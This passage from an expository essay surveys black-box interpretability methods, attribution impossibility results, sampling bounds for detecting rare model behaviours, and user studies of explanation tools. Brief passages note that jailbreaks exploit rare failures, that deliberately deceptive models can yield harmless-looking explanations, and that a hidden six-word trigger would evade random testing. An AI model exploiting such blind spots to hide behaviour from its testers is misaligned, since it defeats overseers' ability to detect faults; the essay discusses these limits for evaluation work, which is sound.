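*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few groups of them matter. It replaces some of the words with a placeholder, records the outcome and repeats this with other selections. It then describes the outcomes as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. Each term is added when an even number of the group's words are present and subtracted when the number is odd. For f, the terms are 0.25 for the empty group, −0.25 for each feature and 0.25 for the pair. For g, they are 0.25 for the empty group,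 −0.375 for each feature and zero for the pair, which shows that g has no interaction.

To find the large terms without testing every group, SPEX chooses which sets of words to hide so that its measurements mix many terms. Most terms are close to zero, so many of these mixtures contain only one large term. Changing the sets in a known pattern flips that term's sign depending on which words are in its group. SPEX identifies the group from the signs, using an algorithm designed to recover messages sent over noisy channels.

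Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by how well it predicted the model's outcomes for 10,000 new random selections of words. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outcomes up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. They also used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. People had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX recovered more of them than other interaction methods did.

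In the same kind of test, SHAP's R² was below zero. This can happen, for example, with a model that returns 1 if all ten words of a sentence are present and 0 otherwise. With an empty sentence as the baseline, each word gets a Shapley value of 0.1. If five words are removed, the values of the other five add up to a prediction of 0.5, but the model returns 0. The attributions divide the original outcome fairly among the words, but they poorly predict the model's outcome for almost every altered sentence.

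One of Kang and colleagues' case studies altered the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SHAP gave the largest negative weights to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

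The main drawback of SPEX was the number of model calls it needs, about 20,000 for 100 features according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold. They noticed that important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. If a group of three words matters, the pairs within it usually do too. Boosted trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outcomes on randomly masked prompts and reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

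Across four datasets with 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX predicted outcomes about 15% to 25% better than the lasso, which scores each feature separately. Butler and colleagues checked for the nested pattern only on inputs that SPEX had already fitted well, so the savings may not extend to prompts that lack this pattern. SPEX can also fail if many interactions matter at once. The language models that ProxySPEX explained were fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

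Neither method needs a model's weights, but both need a number for each response. For generated text, that number is the probability the model assigns to its original answer after some words in the prompt are replaced with placeholders. Many commercial interfaces do not return these probabilities. Prompts full of placeholders are also unlike ordinary text, so the model's responses to them may be poor evidence of how it handles real prompts.

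*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) considers SPEX easy to transfer to other models but notes that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human labels, because the annotators marked which passages supported an answer but not how the passages combined. Agreement with the labels is evidence that SPEX finds the right passages, but it cannot confirm the interactions SPEX reports between them.

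## What mathematics says inputs and outputs can and cannot reveal

Every chart in the preceding sections comes from a finite list of items and outcomes. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, that list establishes what it does on those items. Drawing conclusions about other items requires assuming either that the tested items are a random sample of those the model will receive, or that the model's function has a known shape, such as a score that never falls as income rises. No number of queries can establish how the model computes its answers, because different computations can produce the same outputs, as in the two networks that draw the same skull.

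A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so its behaviour is uncertain even on a prompt that has been tested. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. One harmless answer therefore reveals little about the prompt's rare answers.

### How many random probes it takes

Suppose a share p of the items in some population triggers a behaviour, such as an absurd loan decision. An analyst draws n items independently from that population. Each draw misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

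(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 10,000 inputs triggers a behaviour, 10,000 random probes will miss it about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 probes. If n random probes turn up nothing, the analyst can be 95% confident that the share of inputs that trigger the behaviour is below about 3/n.

This bound holds for any model, regardless of its complexity or number of features, but it requires a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. If a judge model detects only half the cases, the analyst needs twice as many probes.

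A test that finds no failures can still miss rare ones that show up in wide use. If one input in a million triggers a behaviour, 30,000 probes will miss it 97% of the time, but ten million uses will produce about ten cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where improbable events can become certain to happen eventually if enough people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such events from smaller tests by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour and extrapolating to much larger numbers of queries.

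The sampling guarantee no longer holds when the model is used on a different population of items from the one sampled, because p depends on both the model and the population. Suppose a loan model mishandles applicants with foreign addresses, who make up 1 in 10,000 of a bank's customers. If the bank opens a branch near a border and they become 1 in 20, the failure is 500 times as common, although neither the model nor the test results have changed.

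Test results can still bound the failure rate if the analyst can limit how much the population changes. For example, if no kind of applicant becomes more than ten times as common, 30,000 probes without a failure bound the new failure rate at about 0.1% instead of 0.01%. No such limit exists for kinds of applicant that were missing from the sampled population, and a limit doesn't help against people who search for failures on purpose, such as those who write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and suggests building test sets from past usage or small trial releases.

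### Different computations with the same outputs

Two small programs return the absolute value of a number x. One stores a single slope, k = 1, and returns k × |x|. The other stores two slopes, a = 1 and b = 1, and returns a × x when x is zero or positive and −b × x when x is negative. Their outputs match on every input, so it is impossible to distinguish them by querying them.

Now suppose someone retrains both programs on positive numbers only, until 3 gives 6. Retraining sets k to 2 in the single-slope program, so −3 also gives 6. In the other program, it sets a to 2 and leaves b unchanged, so −3 still gives 3. The programs' outputs before retraining did not reveal this difference.

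Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar experiment on neural networks. They built some networks by hand to represent the symmetry of |x| once, and trained others on the same function in the usual way. They then repeatedly retrained both kinds on positive inputs alone, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. The hand-built networks kept their accuracy on negative inputs much better. Among the skull-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues compared, the evolved one also forgot less than the conventionally trained one. The advantage depended on changes that suited the network's internal organisation, and a large enough jump in slope could eliminate it. These networks are small, and the well-organised ones were built by hand or came from Picbreeder, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

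Networks with the same outputs can also differ in their sensitivity to internal noise, as *Not all solutions are created equal* shows for linear networks. In the earlier pair of networks that multiply by six in two steps, an error of 1 in the intermediate value shifts the final answer by 3 in the network that triples last and by 2 in the one that doubles last.

The hidden difference therefore matters to anyone who plans to retrain a model or run it on less precise hardware, or who wants to know how it works, but not to an applicant who wants to know whether the current version will approve a loan.

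He and colleagues turn this limit into a formula. Suppose an analyst wants to establish a claim about a network's mechanism, with a probability of at most α of asserting it falsely. Let D be the average amount of evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to reach the right conclusion needs on average at least

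ln(1/α) / D

trials. For their pair of networks with identical outputs, D is zero for input-output trials. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four.

Equally accurate networks can differ internally even when nobody designs them to. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Examining a network's internals does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks and found that several circuits, and several algorithms, could account for the same behaviour.

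Queries can, however, rule out a mechanism. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to count 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9, correctly, in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. A model that picked out the numbers and added them would have given the same answer to both questions, so GPT-3 was not doing that. Correct answers to both would not have proved that it was using this method. Kumar and colleagues note that such errors become less common as models grow, but larger models may still use separate mechanisms for the same task.

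### What an attribution cannot settle

Analysts often use attributions to predict the effect of a change, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant or whether removing a watermark from an X-ray would alter a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions. Their theorem applies to every method with two properties:

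- **Completeness:** an item's attributions add up to its outcome minus the average outcome over a set of baseline items.
- **Linearity:** if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients for suitably smooth models.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of how the outcome responds to a feature near the item, such as "it rises" and "it falls". It assumes that some baseline items have values of that feature outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in either way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition.

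Under these assumptions, every rule for interpreting the attributions satisfies

(chance of a correct answer if the outcome rises) + (chance of a correct answer if it falls) ≤ 1

Each chance is the rule's chance on the model of that kind where it does worst. Tossing a coin gives a sum of exactly 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the item but receive the same attribution. In the example below, the applicant's income is 50 (in thousands) and the single baseline applicant's is 20. Both models depend only on income and are linear between the values shown.

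| Income | 20 (baseline) | 40 | 50 (applicant) | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score from model B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Linearity and completeness together give every ignored feature an attribution of zero. Income must therefore account for the whole difference from the baseline, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, in both models. A raise would help under model A but not under model B, so a user can't infer from the +0.2 that it would help. The general proof extends this result to any two local behaviours and any attribution. It fixes the behaviour near the item, then changes the line's slope outside that range until the baseline average gives the desired attribution. Similarly, the models f and g in the previous section had the same SHAP chart at one item but responded differently to a change.

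The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked how well the attributions predicted both which direction raised the outcome and whether the outcome was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and two methods based on the gradient at the item sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because the networks trained on tables were simpler.

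SHAP and integrated gradients do badly partly because they also depend on how the model treats baseline inputs, which may be very different from the one being explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and recommends that researchers report theirs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, disagreement between different models' feature rankings is unavoidable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Researchers have also built deliberately deceptive models, whose explanations look harmless although their behaviour is not.

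### Asking the model directly

One more query, at an income of 60, distinguishes model A, which returns 0.6, from model B, which returns 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude from their theorem that an analyst who can state a question precisely may do better to answer it by querying the model than to compute a general summary.

Querying a model at an income of 60,000 does not show its score at 57,000, and in principle the model could give any score between two tested incomes. A Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how fast the score can change, restricts the possibilities. Suppose the score cannot change by more than 0.01 for each 1,000 of income, and the model gives the same score at 40,000, 45,000, 50,000, 55,000 and 60,000. Every income in that range is within 2,500 of a tested one, so the score cannot differ from the tested value by more than 0.025.

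Covering ten features in this way, with five values each, would take 5¹⁰ queries, or nearly ten million. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse random queries instead. Let δ be the width of the range tested for each feature, ε the smallest response that matters and L the limit on how fast the outcome can change. With d features and n random queries, they put the chance of detecting such a response at

1 − [1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵈ]ⁿ

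For ten pixels in a watermark, with L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% response to changes of up to 5%, with no false alarms. But the formula assumes the region where the model responds lies entirely inside the tested range. If the response peaks in a corner, where all ten pixels take their extreme values, that region can be about 1,000 times smaller and the search about 1,000 times longer. They also prove that, without further assumptions, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, so direct querying works best for narrow questions.

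### Assumptions that make a few probes informative

Smoothness also determines whether explanations of single predictions are informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one item is not informative, because a small change to the function near that item can give it any slope there without affecting the function elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if slopes and curvature have known limits. SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees, but not about decision trees in general. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the item.

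Monotonicity means that a change in a given direction never lowers the outcome. This property would rule out model B, whose score falls as income rises from 40 to 60. If approval never becomes less likely as income rises or debt falls, then approving an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 20 means approving everyone who earns more and owes less, other things being equal. If a monotonic model assigns the same grade to the weakest and strongest possible members of a group, everyone in between gets that grade too. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses this fact, which means two queries can determine the grade of a whole group.

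Monotonicity also speeds up the search for counterfactuals. Suppose one of 1,000 yes-or-no features decides an application. Testing the features separately could take 1,000 queries. But in a monotone model, favourable changes cannot cancel each other out, so an analyst can change 500 features at once and see which half contains the deciding feature by whether the decision flips. By repeating this on the remaining half each time, the analyst can find the feature in ten queries.

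Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals*, extend this advantage to decisions that take several changes to flip. Trying every combination of three features out of 1,000 takes about 166 million queries. The number of queries their algorithm needs depends mainly on the model's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features that could each flip the decision for a single item. It grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on all monotone models.

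An assumption of few interactions can have an even larger effect. Twenty features that are either present or absent form over a million possible items. If features interact only in pairs, an analyst can query the item with no features, the 20 items with one and the 190 items with two. These 211 outputs determine all the others, because each of the others is a sum of effects the analyst has already measured.

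An analyst does not need to know in advance which features interact. *Learning to Understand* (2024) represents a model as a sum of terms, each of which contributes only when all its features are present. If only K terms are non-zero and they are scattered at random, its algorithm can find them with a number of queries roughly proportional to K times the number of features. In three models with about 20 features, including one for diagnosing breast cancer, a few thousand terms reproduced the outputs almost perfectly. For continuous features, Tyagi and Vybiral's *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (2018) gives algorithms that, with high probability, identify exactly which features interact if each interaction involves only a few features.

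The number of terms a model needs also depends on their form. The model f = x₁x₂ needs only one term if the terms are products of features, but four if they are the odd-and-even terms that SPEX uses. More generally, *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) points out that a rule requiring d features at once needs 2ᵈ odd-and-even terms.

A few queries can disprove any of these assumptions. The What-If Tool's census network is not monotone in capital gains. Confirming an assumption is harder, and the sampling bound applies again. If a fitted formula with only pairwise interactions correctly predicts 30,000 fresh random items, an analyst can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 items from that population. But suppose a language model misbehaves only when six particular words appear together, and each word independently occurs in 1% of prompts. Only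 about one random prompt in a trillion would contain all six, so the check would almost certainly miss the behaviour, but anyone who knew the words could trigger it at will.

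## Case studies of people using these tools

Most of the published evidence on whether people find anything worth knowing when they inspect their own models comes from case studies in which a tool's makers describe what a few users discovered. The mathematical limits apply to every analyst, but they do not show whether such inspection is useful in practice.

### Faults in the code around a model

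Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher at a large technology company who wanted to know how different features affected the numeric predictions of a model the company was already using. The researcher loaded a random sample of 2,000 test items into the What-If Tool, edited some feature values by hand and then looked at the curves for individual items. For one feature, every curve was flat, although the researcher had expected the feature to have a large effect. Because each curve was for a single item, averaging could not have hidden an effect. The researcher searched the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model in service, although the model had learned to use it in training. The researcher fixed the bug, which had existed for some time.

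In another case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier value, the time since then and other features. The second version was trained on a newer dataset, prepared by slightly different code. The engineer noticed that the first version's predictions were almost always higher than the second's, and plotted the target values in both training sets against the earlier measurements. In the first set, the target was almost always larger than the earlier measurement. The engineer had not expected this pattern, and it did not appear in the second set. The code for the first set had swapped the first and last measurements.

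Ordinary testing did not reveal this bug because the same code had prepared both the training and test data. Suppose a patient's measurement fell from 150 to 130. The swapped record gives 130 as the starting value and 150 as the correct answer, so a model that predicts 149 appears to be off by only 1. The engineer said, "The model was just solving a different problem." Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) write in *Manifold*, a paper about a model-comparison tool developed at Uber, that coding errors are relatively easy to notice because they usually do catastrophic damage to performance, but this bug was an exception.

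In both cases someone confirmed the fault in the code, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible reading of a chart. Wexler and colleagues do not report how much the repairs improved the predictions. Both diagnoses also required more than black-box access. Someone who could only query the two health models would have learned that they disagreed, but not why.

### Missing values

In *Data-Driven Healthcare*, Perer mentions a four-month case study in which five data scientists used Prospector, which he helped design, in their work on predicting diabetes onset for 4,000 patients. One fault that Prospector exposed was the dip in predicted risk at the average glucose value. The model gives a patient whose glucose really is average the low risk it learned mainly from people whose glucose nobody had measured. Adding a feature that records whether the hospital measured glucose might fix this.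 Krause and colleagues do not report in their workshop paper who noticed the dip or whether anyone retrained the model. The histogram supports their diagnosis, but correcting the model would have tested it.

Missing records also affected the hospital-admission models that Krause and colleagues studied with a doctor and a machine learning expert from NYU Langone Medical Center. Admitted patients wait about two hours in the emergency department while staff prepare a bed, and the team hoped to shorten this wait by predicting admissions from the first medications a doctor orders. Their first dataset covered 5,980 patients and 398 medications. On the test patients, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it had an 80% chance of scoring a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one. Guessing would give 50%.

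The team later collected a larger dataset of 154,580 patients, and the AUC of the best medication-only model fell to 0.68. Many patients had the same score. When the team looked at the explanation for that score, they found nearly 63,000 test patients, about half the total, with no recorded medication. The model predicted that all of them would go home, but the hospital had admitted more than 11,000. The first dataset had not included such patients, and removing them from the second brought the AUC back to 0.80.

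Krause and colleagues suspected a recording error. The recovery shows that these patients caused the drop, but it does not confirm an error. A model whose only inputs are medications must give the same score to every patient with none recorded, whether the hospital failed to record their drugs or never gave them any.

Such faults may well be common. *To impute or not to impute* (2025) surveyed 70 machine learning researchers and engineers and found that most did not make informed decisions about how to handle missing data. It also cites an analysis of more than 1.7 million cases in an American cancer database, in which 54.9% of patients had at least one missing or incomplete value.

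### A more accurate model that was less useful

The hospital team also used the display to look for patients whom the model could not predict well. One group had received diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast agent given before a scan. The hospital had admitted 31 of these 103 patients, close to the overall rate. Their records showed that a scan was planned but not what it found, so the model could not predict well which of them would be admitted. Another group had received two drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease and nothing else. The hospital had admitted 7 of these 25 patients, again close to the overall rate. No model could separate patients with identical records, so the team decided to add each patient's final diagnosis to the data.

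With diagnoses included, the best AUC on the larger dataset rose from 0.68 to 0.88. But the explanations now consisted almost entirely of diagnoses, such as sepsis or a blocked bowel, rather than medications. The model had become little more than a table of admission rates for each diagnosis. Its predictions would also come too late to save much time, because doctors decide whether to admit a patient when they make the final diagnosis. The team preferred the less accurate medication model. Because they knew which groups it predicted well, they could rely on it for those patients and wait for the doctor's decision about the others.

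Choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the wrong model for this purpose. The team already knew that diagnoses arrive late when they added them, but the display showed how completely the diagnoses had replaced the medications. Krause and colleagues report no trial in the emergency department, so the greater usefulness of the medication model is the team's judgement and not a measured result.

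The largest group in the new display had the diagnosis "Unspecified". The team traced this label to an old policy that let doctors omit the diagnosis of a patient they admitted. But the hospital had admitted only about 80% of the 2,619 patients in the group, and the team could not explain the label for the rest. The doctors also noticed patients who had gone home with medications that usually indicate a serious condition. This may indicate a problem in the hospital's procedures, even if the model described them correctly.

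### Differences between groups of people

Students at MIT used the What-If Tool to study police searches, with data on more than 150,000 encounters recorded by the Boston police from 2011 to 2015. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether an officer had searched or frisked the person. Its features were the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and location of the encounter, and the officer's identity. The students expected age, gender and race to matter, and concluded that all three did, but that the officer's identity mattered most.

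They may have overestimated the officer's importance because they concentrated on people with scores near 0.5, where even a small change can reverse the prediction. An officer's weight in the model could also reflect an assignment rather than a personal inclination. For example, the officer might work in a unit that mostly stops people it already intends to search.

The students then compared the model's errors across racial groups. They used a standard called equal opportunity, which requires the model to be right equally often in each group about the people officers actually searched. By this measure, they concluded that white people had the greatest advantage and Hispanic people a slight one, while Black people had a slight disadvantage and Asian people a significant one. Wexler and colleagues don't report the group sizes or the model's accuracy. If officers had searched only 20 people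 in a group, a 50% rate of correct predictions would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, enough to produce a large gap by chance. And if the model imitated the officers poorly, its errors would be weak evidence about the police department.

### Comparing models by where they disagree

Manifold plots the scores of two models against each other. The user selects items on which the models disagree or are both wrong, and a second view shows how those items differ from the rest in their features. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two public datasets because Uber's data was sensitive.

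For the first dataset, a data scientist built 12 models that identify which of three authors wrote an excerpt from a horror story. The two best were a neural network and a much simpler model based on word counts. The data scientist selected excerpts that the simpler model had classified correctly but the network had confidently misattributed to H. P. Lovecraft. Most were by Edgar Allan Poe. The most frequent word in them was "old", which is also common in Lovecraft's stories, so the data scientist considered removing the word or giving it less weight.

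A word can be frequent among a model's errors without causing them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations need verification. The data scientist could have tested this one by deleting "old" from the selected excerpts and sending them to the network again, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that anyone did. If the predictions had not changed, the explanation would have been wrong.

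The second case did include a test. A user trained five models to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the date, then selected the hours when the two best models both predicted too many rentals and the hours when both predicted too few. The two groups differed most in time of day, temperature and wind speed. The user turned these differences into new features and trained another model, which reduced the error by about 4.5%, from 0.357 to 0.341. But the new model also combined earlier ones, which often reduces error by itself, so it is unclear how much the display contributed.

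Zhang and colleagues also interviewed ten Uber researchers, data scientists and engineers who worked on models every day. They found it useful to see two models' results in the same chart, and one researcher reported finding the phrases that made results differ between groups of texts. The published feedback does not describe a specific fault in any of Uber's models. Two data scientists were confused at first because the chart plotted predictions of "no" on the negative half of an axis, which made them look like negative probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had also considered grouping the items automatically. Users struggled to see why certain items belonged together, and early results suggested that features built from very small groups overfitted the training data.

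### What the reports leave out

These cases show that people can use black-box displays to find real faults in models, including faults that standard accuracy tests had missed, but they don't show how often this happens. Wexler and colleagues tried early versions of the What-If Tool with four teams and eight individuals at their company, then held one workshop for five novices and another for more than 70 people. They present three case studies and do not say how many users found nothing. A tool that exposes three out of four faults could have produced these three published discoveries, but so could one that exposes three out of a hundred.

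The people who choose which cases to publish usually have a stake in the tool. Wexler, Zhang and Krause, with their colleagues, each described their own systems, and the doctor and the machine learning expert in the hospital study were among its authors. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviewed research on visual tools for machine learning and found gaps between what researchers claim for their systems and what they evaluate. Newer reports on language models often have the same weakness. For example, Docent's own builders reported its findings, though they checked some of them with new runs.

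The reports also lack a comparison with other methods. For most of these discoveries, a simpler test might have worked as well:

| Problem | Simpler test |
|---|---|
| A feature never reaches the model in service | Log the model's inputs in service and compare them with the training data |
| Code swaps two measurements | Compare a few prepared records with the originals |
| Missing glucose values look like average ones | Count how often each value occurs |
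| Half the patients have no medication | Count the empty records |
| Diagnoses arrive with the decision | List when the hospital records each feature |
| Predicted searches depend on the officer | Compare officers' search rates in the raw data |

These tests are obvious only in hindsight, though. A large project could run hundreds of them, and the engineer with the swapped measurements had not suspected a bug. A display may be most useful for suggesting which test to run, but a case study without a comparison group cannot show whether the display does this better than an hour of reading the data.

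Displays can also suggest problems that do not exist. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a scatter plot for a model that sorts clothes into 14 types and is right only 61% of the time. An expert can look for dots of one colour among dots of another and correct their labels. But Hullman warns that the algorithm that arranges the dots can imply structure that is not in the data. Someone who acted on a false cluster could waste time or make the labels worse, and such a mistake is unlikely to be published as a case study.

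Almost every investigation here began when a chart contradicted what someone expected. The researcher thought the feature with the flat curve should matter, and the engineer did not expect the later measurements to be higher. A fault that produces a plausible curve would not prompt anyone to search the code, so case studies probably overrepresent faults that look strange. Case studies also overrepresent experts. Wexler and colleagues hoped journalists and activists would use the What-If Tool, but it requires a trained model and a dataset, so the team worked mostly with people who already had some machine learning experience.

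## Controlled experiments on whether the displays help people

In controlled experiments, researchers measure people's performance with and without a display, or with two versions of it, and keep the rest of the task the same. The results are much less favourable than those of the case studies, which lack this comparison.

### What the experiments measure

In a forward simulation test, a participant sees a new loan application and predicts whether the model will approve it. In a counterfactual simulation test, the participant sees an application and the model's decision, then predicts what the model would decide if, for example, the applicant's income were 10,000 higher. Someone who understands the model should do well on both. Some researchers instead plant a fault in the data and count how many people notice it, or check whether people make better decisions, such as approving more of the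 applicants who go on to repay. The easiest approach is to ask people how confident they are, how much they trust the model or how good they find an explanation.

People can score well on a simulation test without understanding the model. If a model is right about 90% of applicants, someone who judges every applicant correctly can predict 90% of its decisions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by using equal numbers of items that the model got right and wrong, so that the same strategy would score only 50%. In the forward test, they also explained one set of items and tested people on another, because a LIME chart includes the model's predicted probability, which would give away the answer.

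Decisions are harder to interpret, because a person who always copies a model that is right 70% of the time will also be right 70% of the time, without understanding anything. Some researchers therefore look separately at the cases where the person and the model initially disagreed, and count how often the person accepts good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

### Predicting what a model will do

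Hase and Bansal tested undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests, using two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, and inputs that satisfy it will very probably get the same prediction. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits to the input that ends in a different prediction. Prototype compares the input with a similar known case, and Composite combines LIME with these three. LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary work on any black box, but Prototype requires a specially built neural network.

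In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new items. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's response to altered items, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points. The two left columns and the two right columns group the same responses in different ways.

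| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. At the 5% level, 20 comparisons would produce one significant result on average even if no explanation helped. The margins of error are wide, mostly between 8 and 11 points, so several of the other explanations could have benefits that the experiment was too small to detect.

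An explanation can be accurate but useless for this task. In one example, the network classified a film review's sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive, and participants had to predict how it would classify a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. Anchor's rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't cover the new version. LIME gave small weights to all the changed words, which suggested that the prediction would stay positive. But it became negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

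Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On census records, Composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better with the explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is consistent with a modest link, but high ratings are poor evidence that an explanation works.

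### Finding planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted some of these problems in census data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if filling in missing values. As a result, the predicted chance of a high income jumped at 38, much like the dip at average glucose in Prospector.

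Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the data and a trained model in a computer notebook. Five used SHAP plots of a boosted tree model. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. These curves are the model itself, so displaying them was a white-box method.

Only four of the eleven participants questioned the jump at 38, although Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Three noticed that two features contained the same information, and one noticed that three categories of government employee were duplicates. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

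Everyone who looked for the faults in this part of the research had a display, so it was not a controlled test of whether the displays help. The experimental part was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned each person to the GAM or SHAP, and to normal or manipulated charts. In the manipulated charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

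People who saw the manipulated charts had less confidence in the model, so having a chart did not simply reassure them. But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, or significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deployment. GAM users read values off the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. But the two groups saw different models, so the difference may not be due to the charts alone.

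Few people in either group knew what the charts showed. Asked to describe the axis for each feature's score, 5.6% did so accurately for charts of a single prediction and 1.9% for charts of the whole model. Everyone had access to a tutorial that explained the scores, but about half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

### Seeing inside a simple model

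*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether a model simple enough to read avoids these problems. A total of 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

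In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worse than people who saw no coefficients. Seeing the simple model's coefficients did not make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by copying the model's prices than by adjusting them.

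One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

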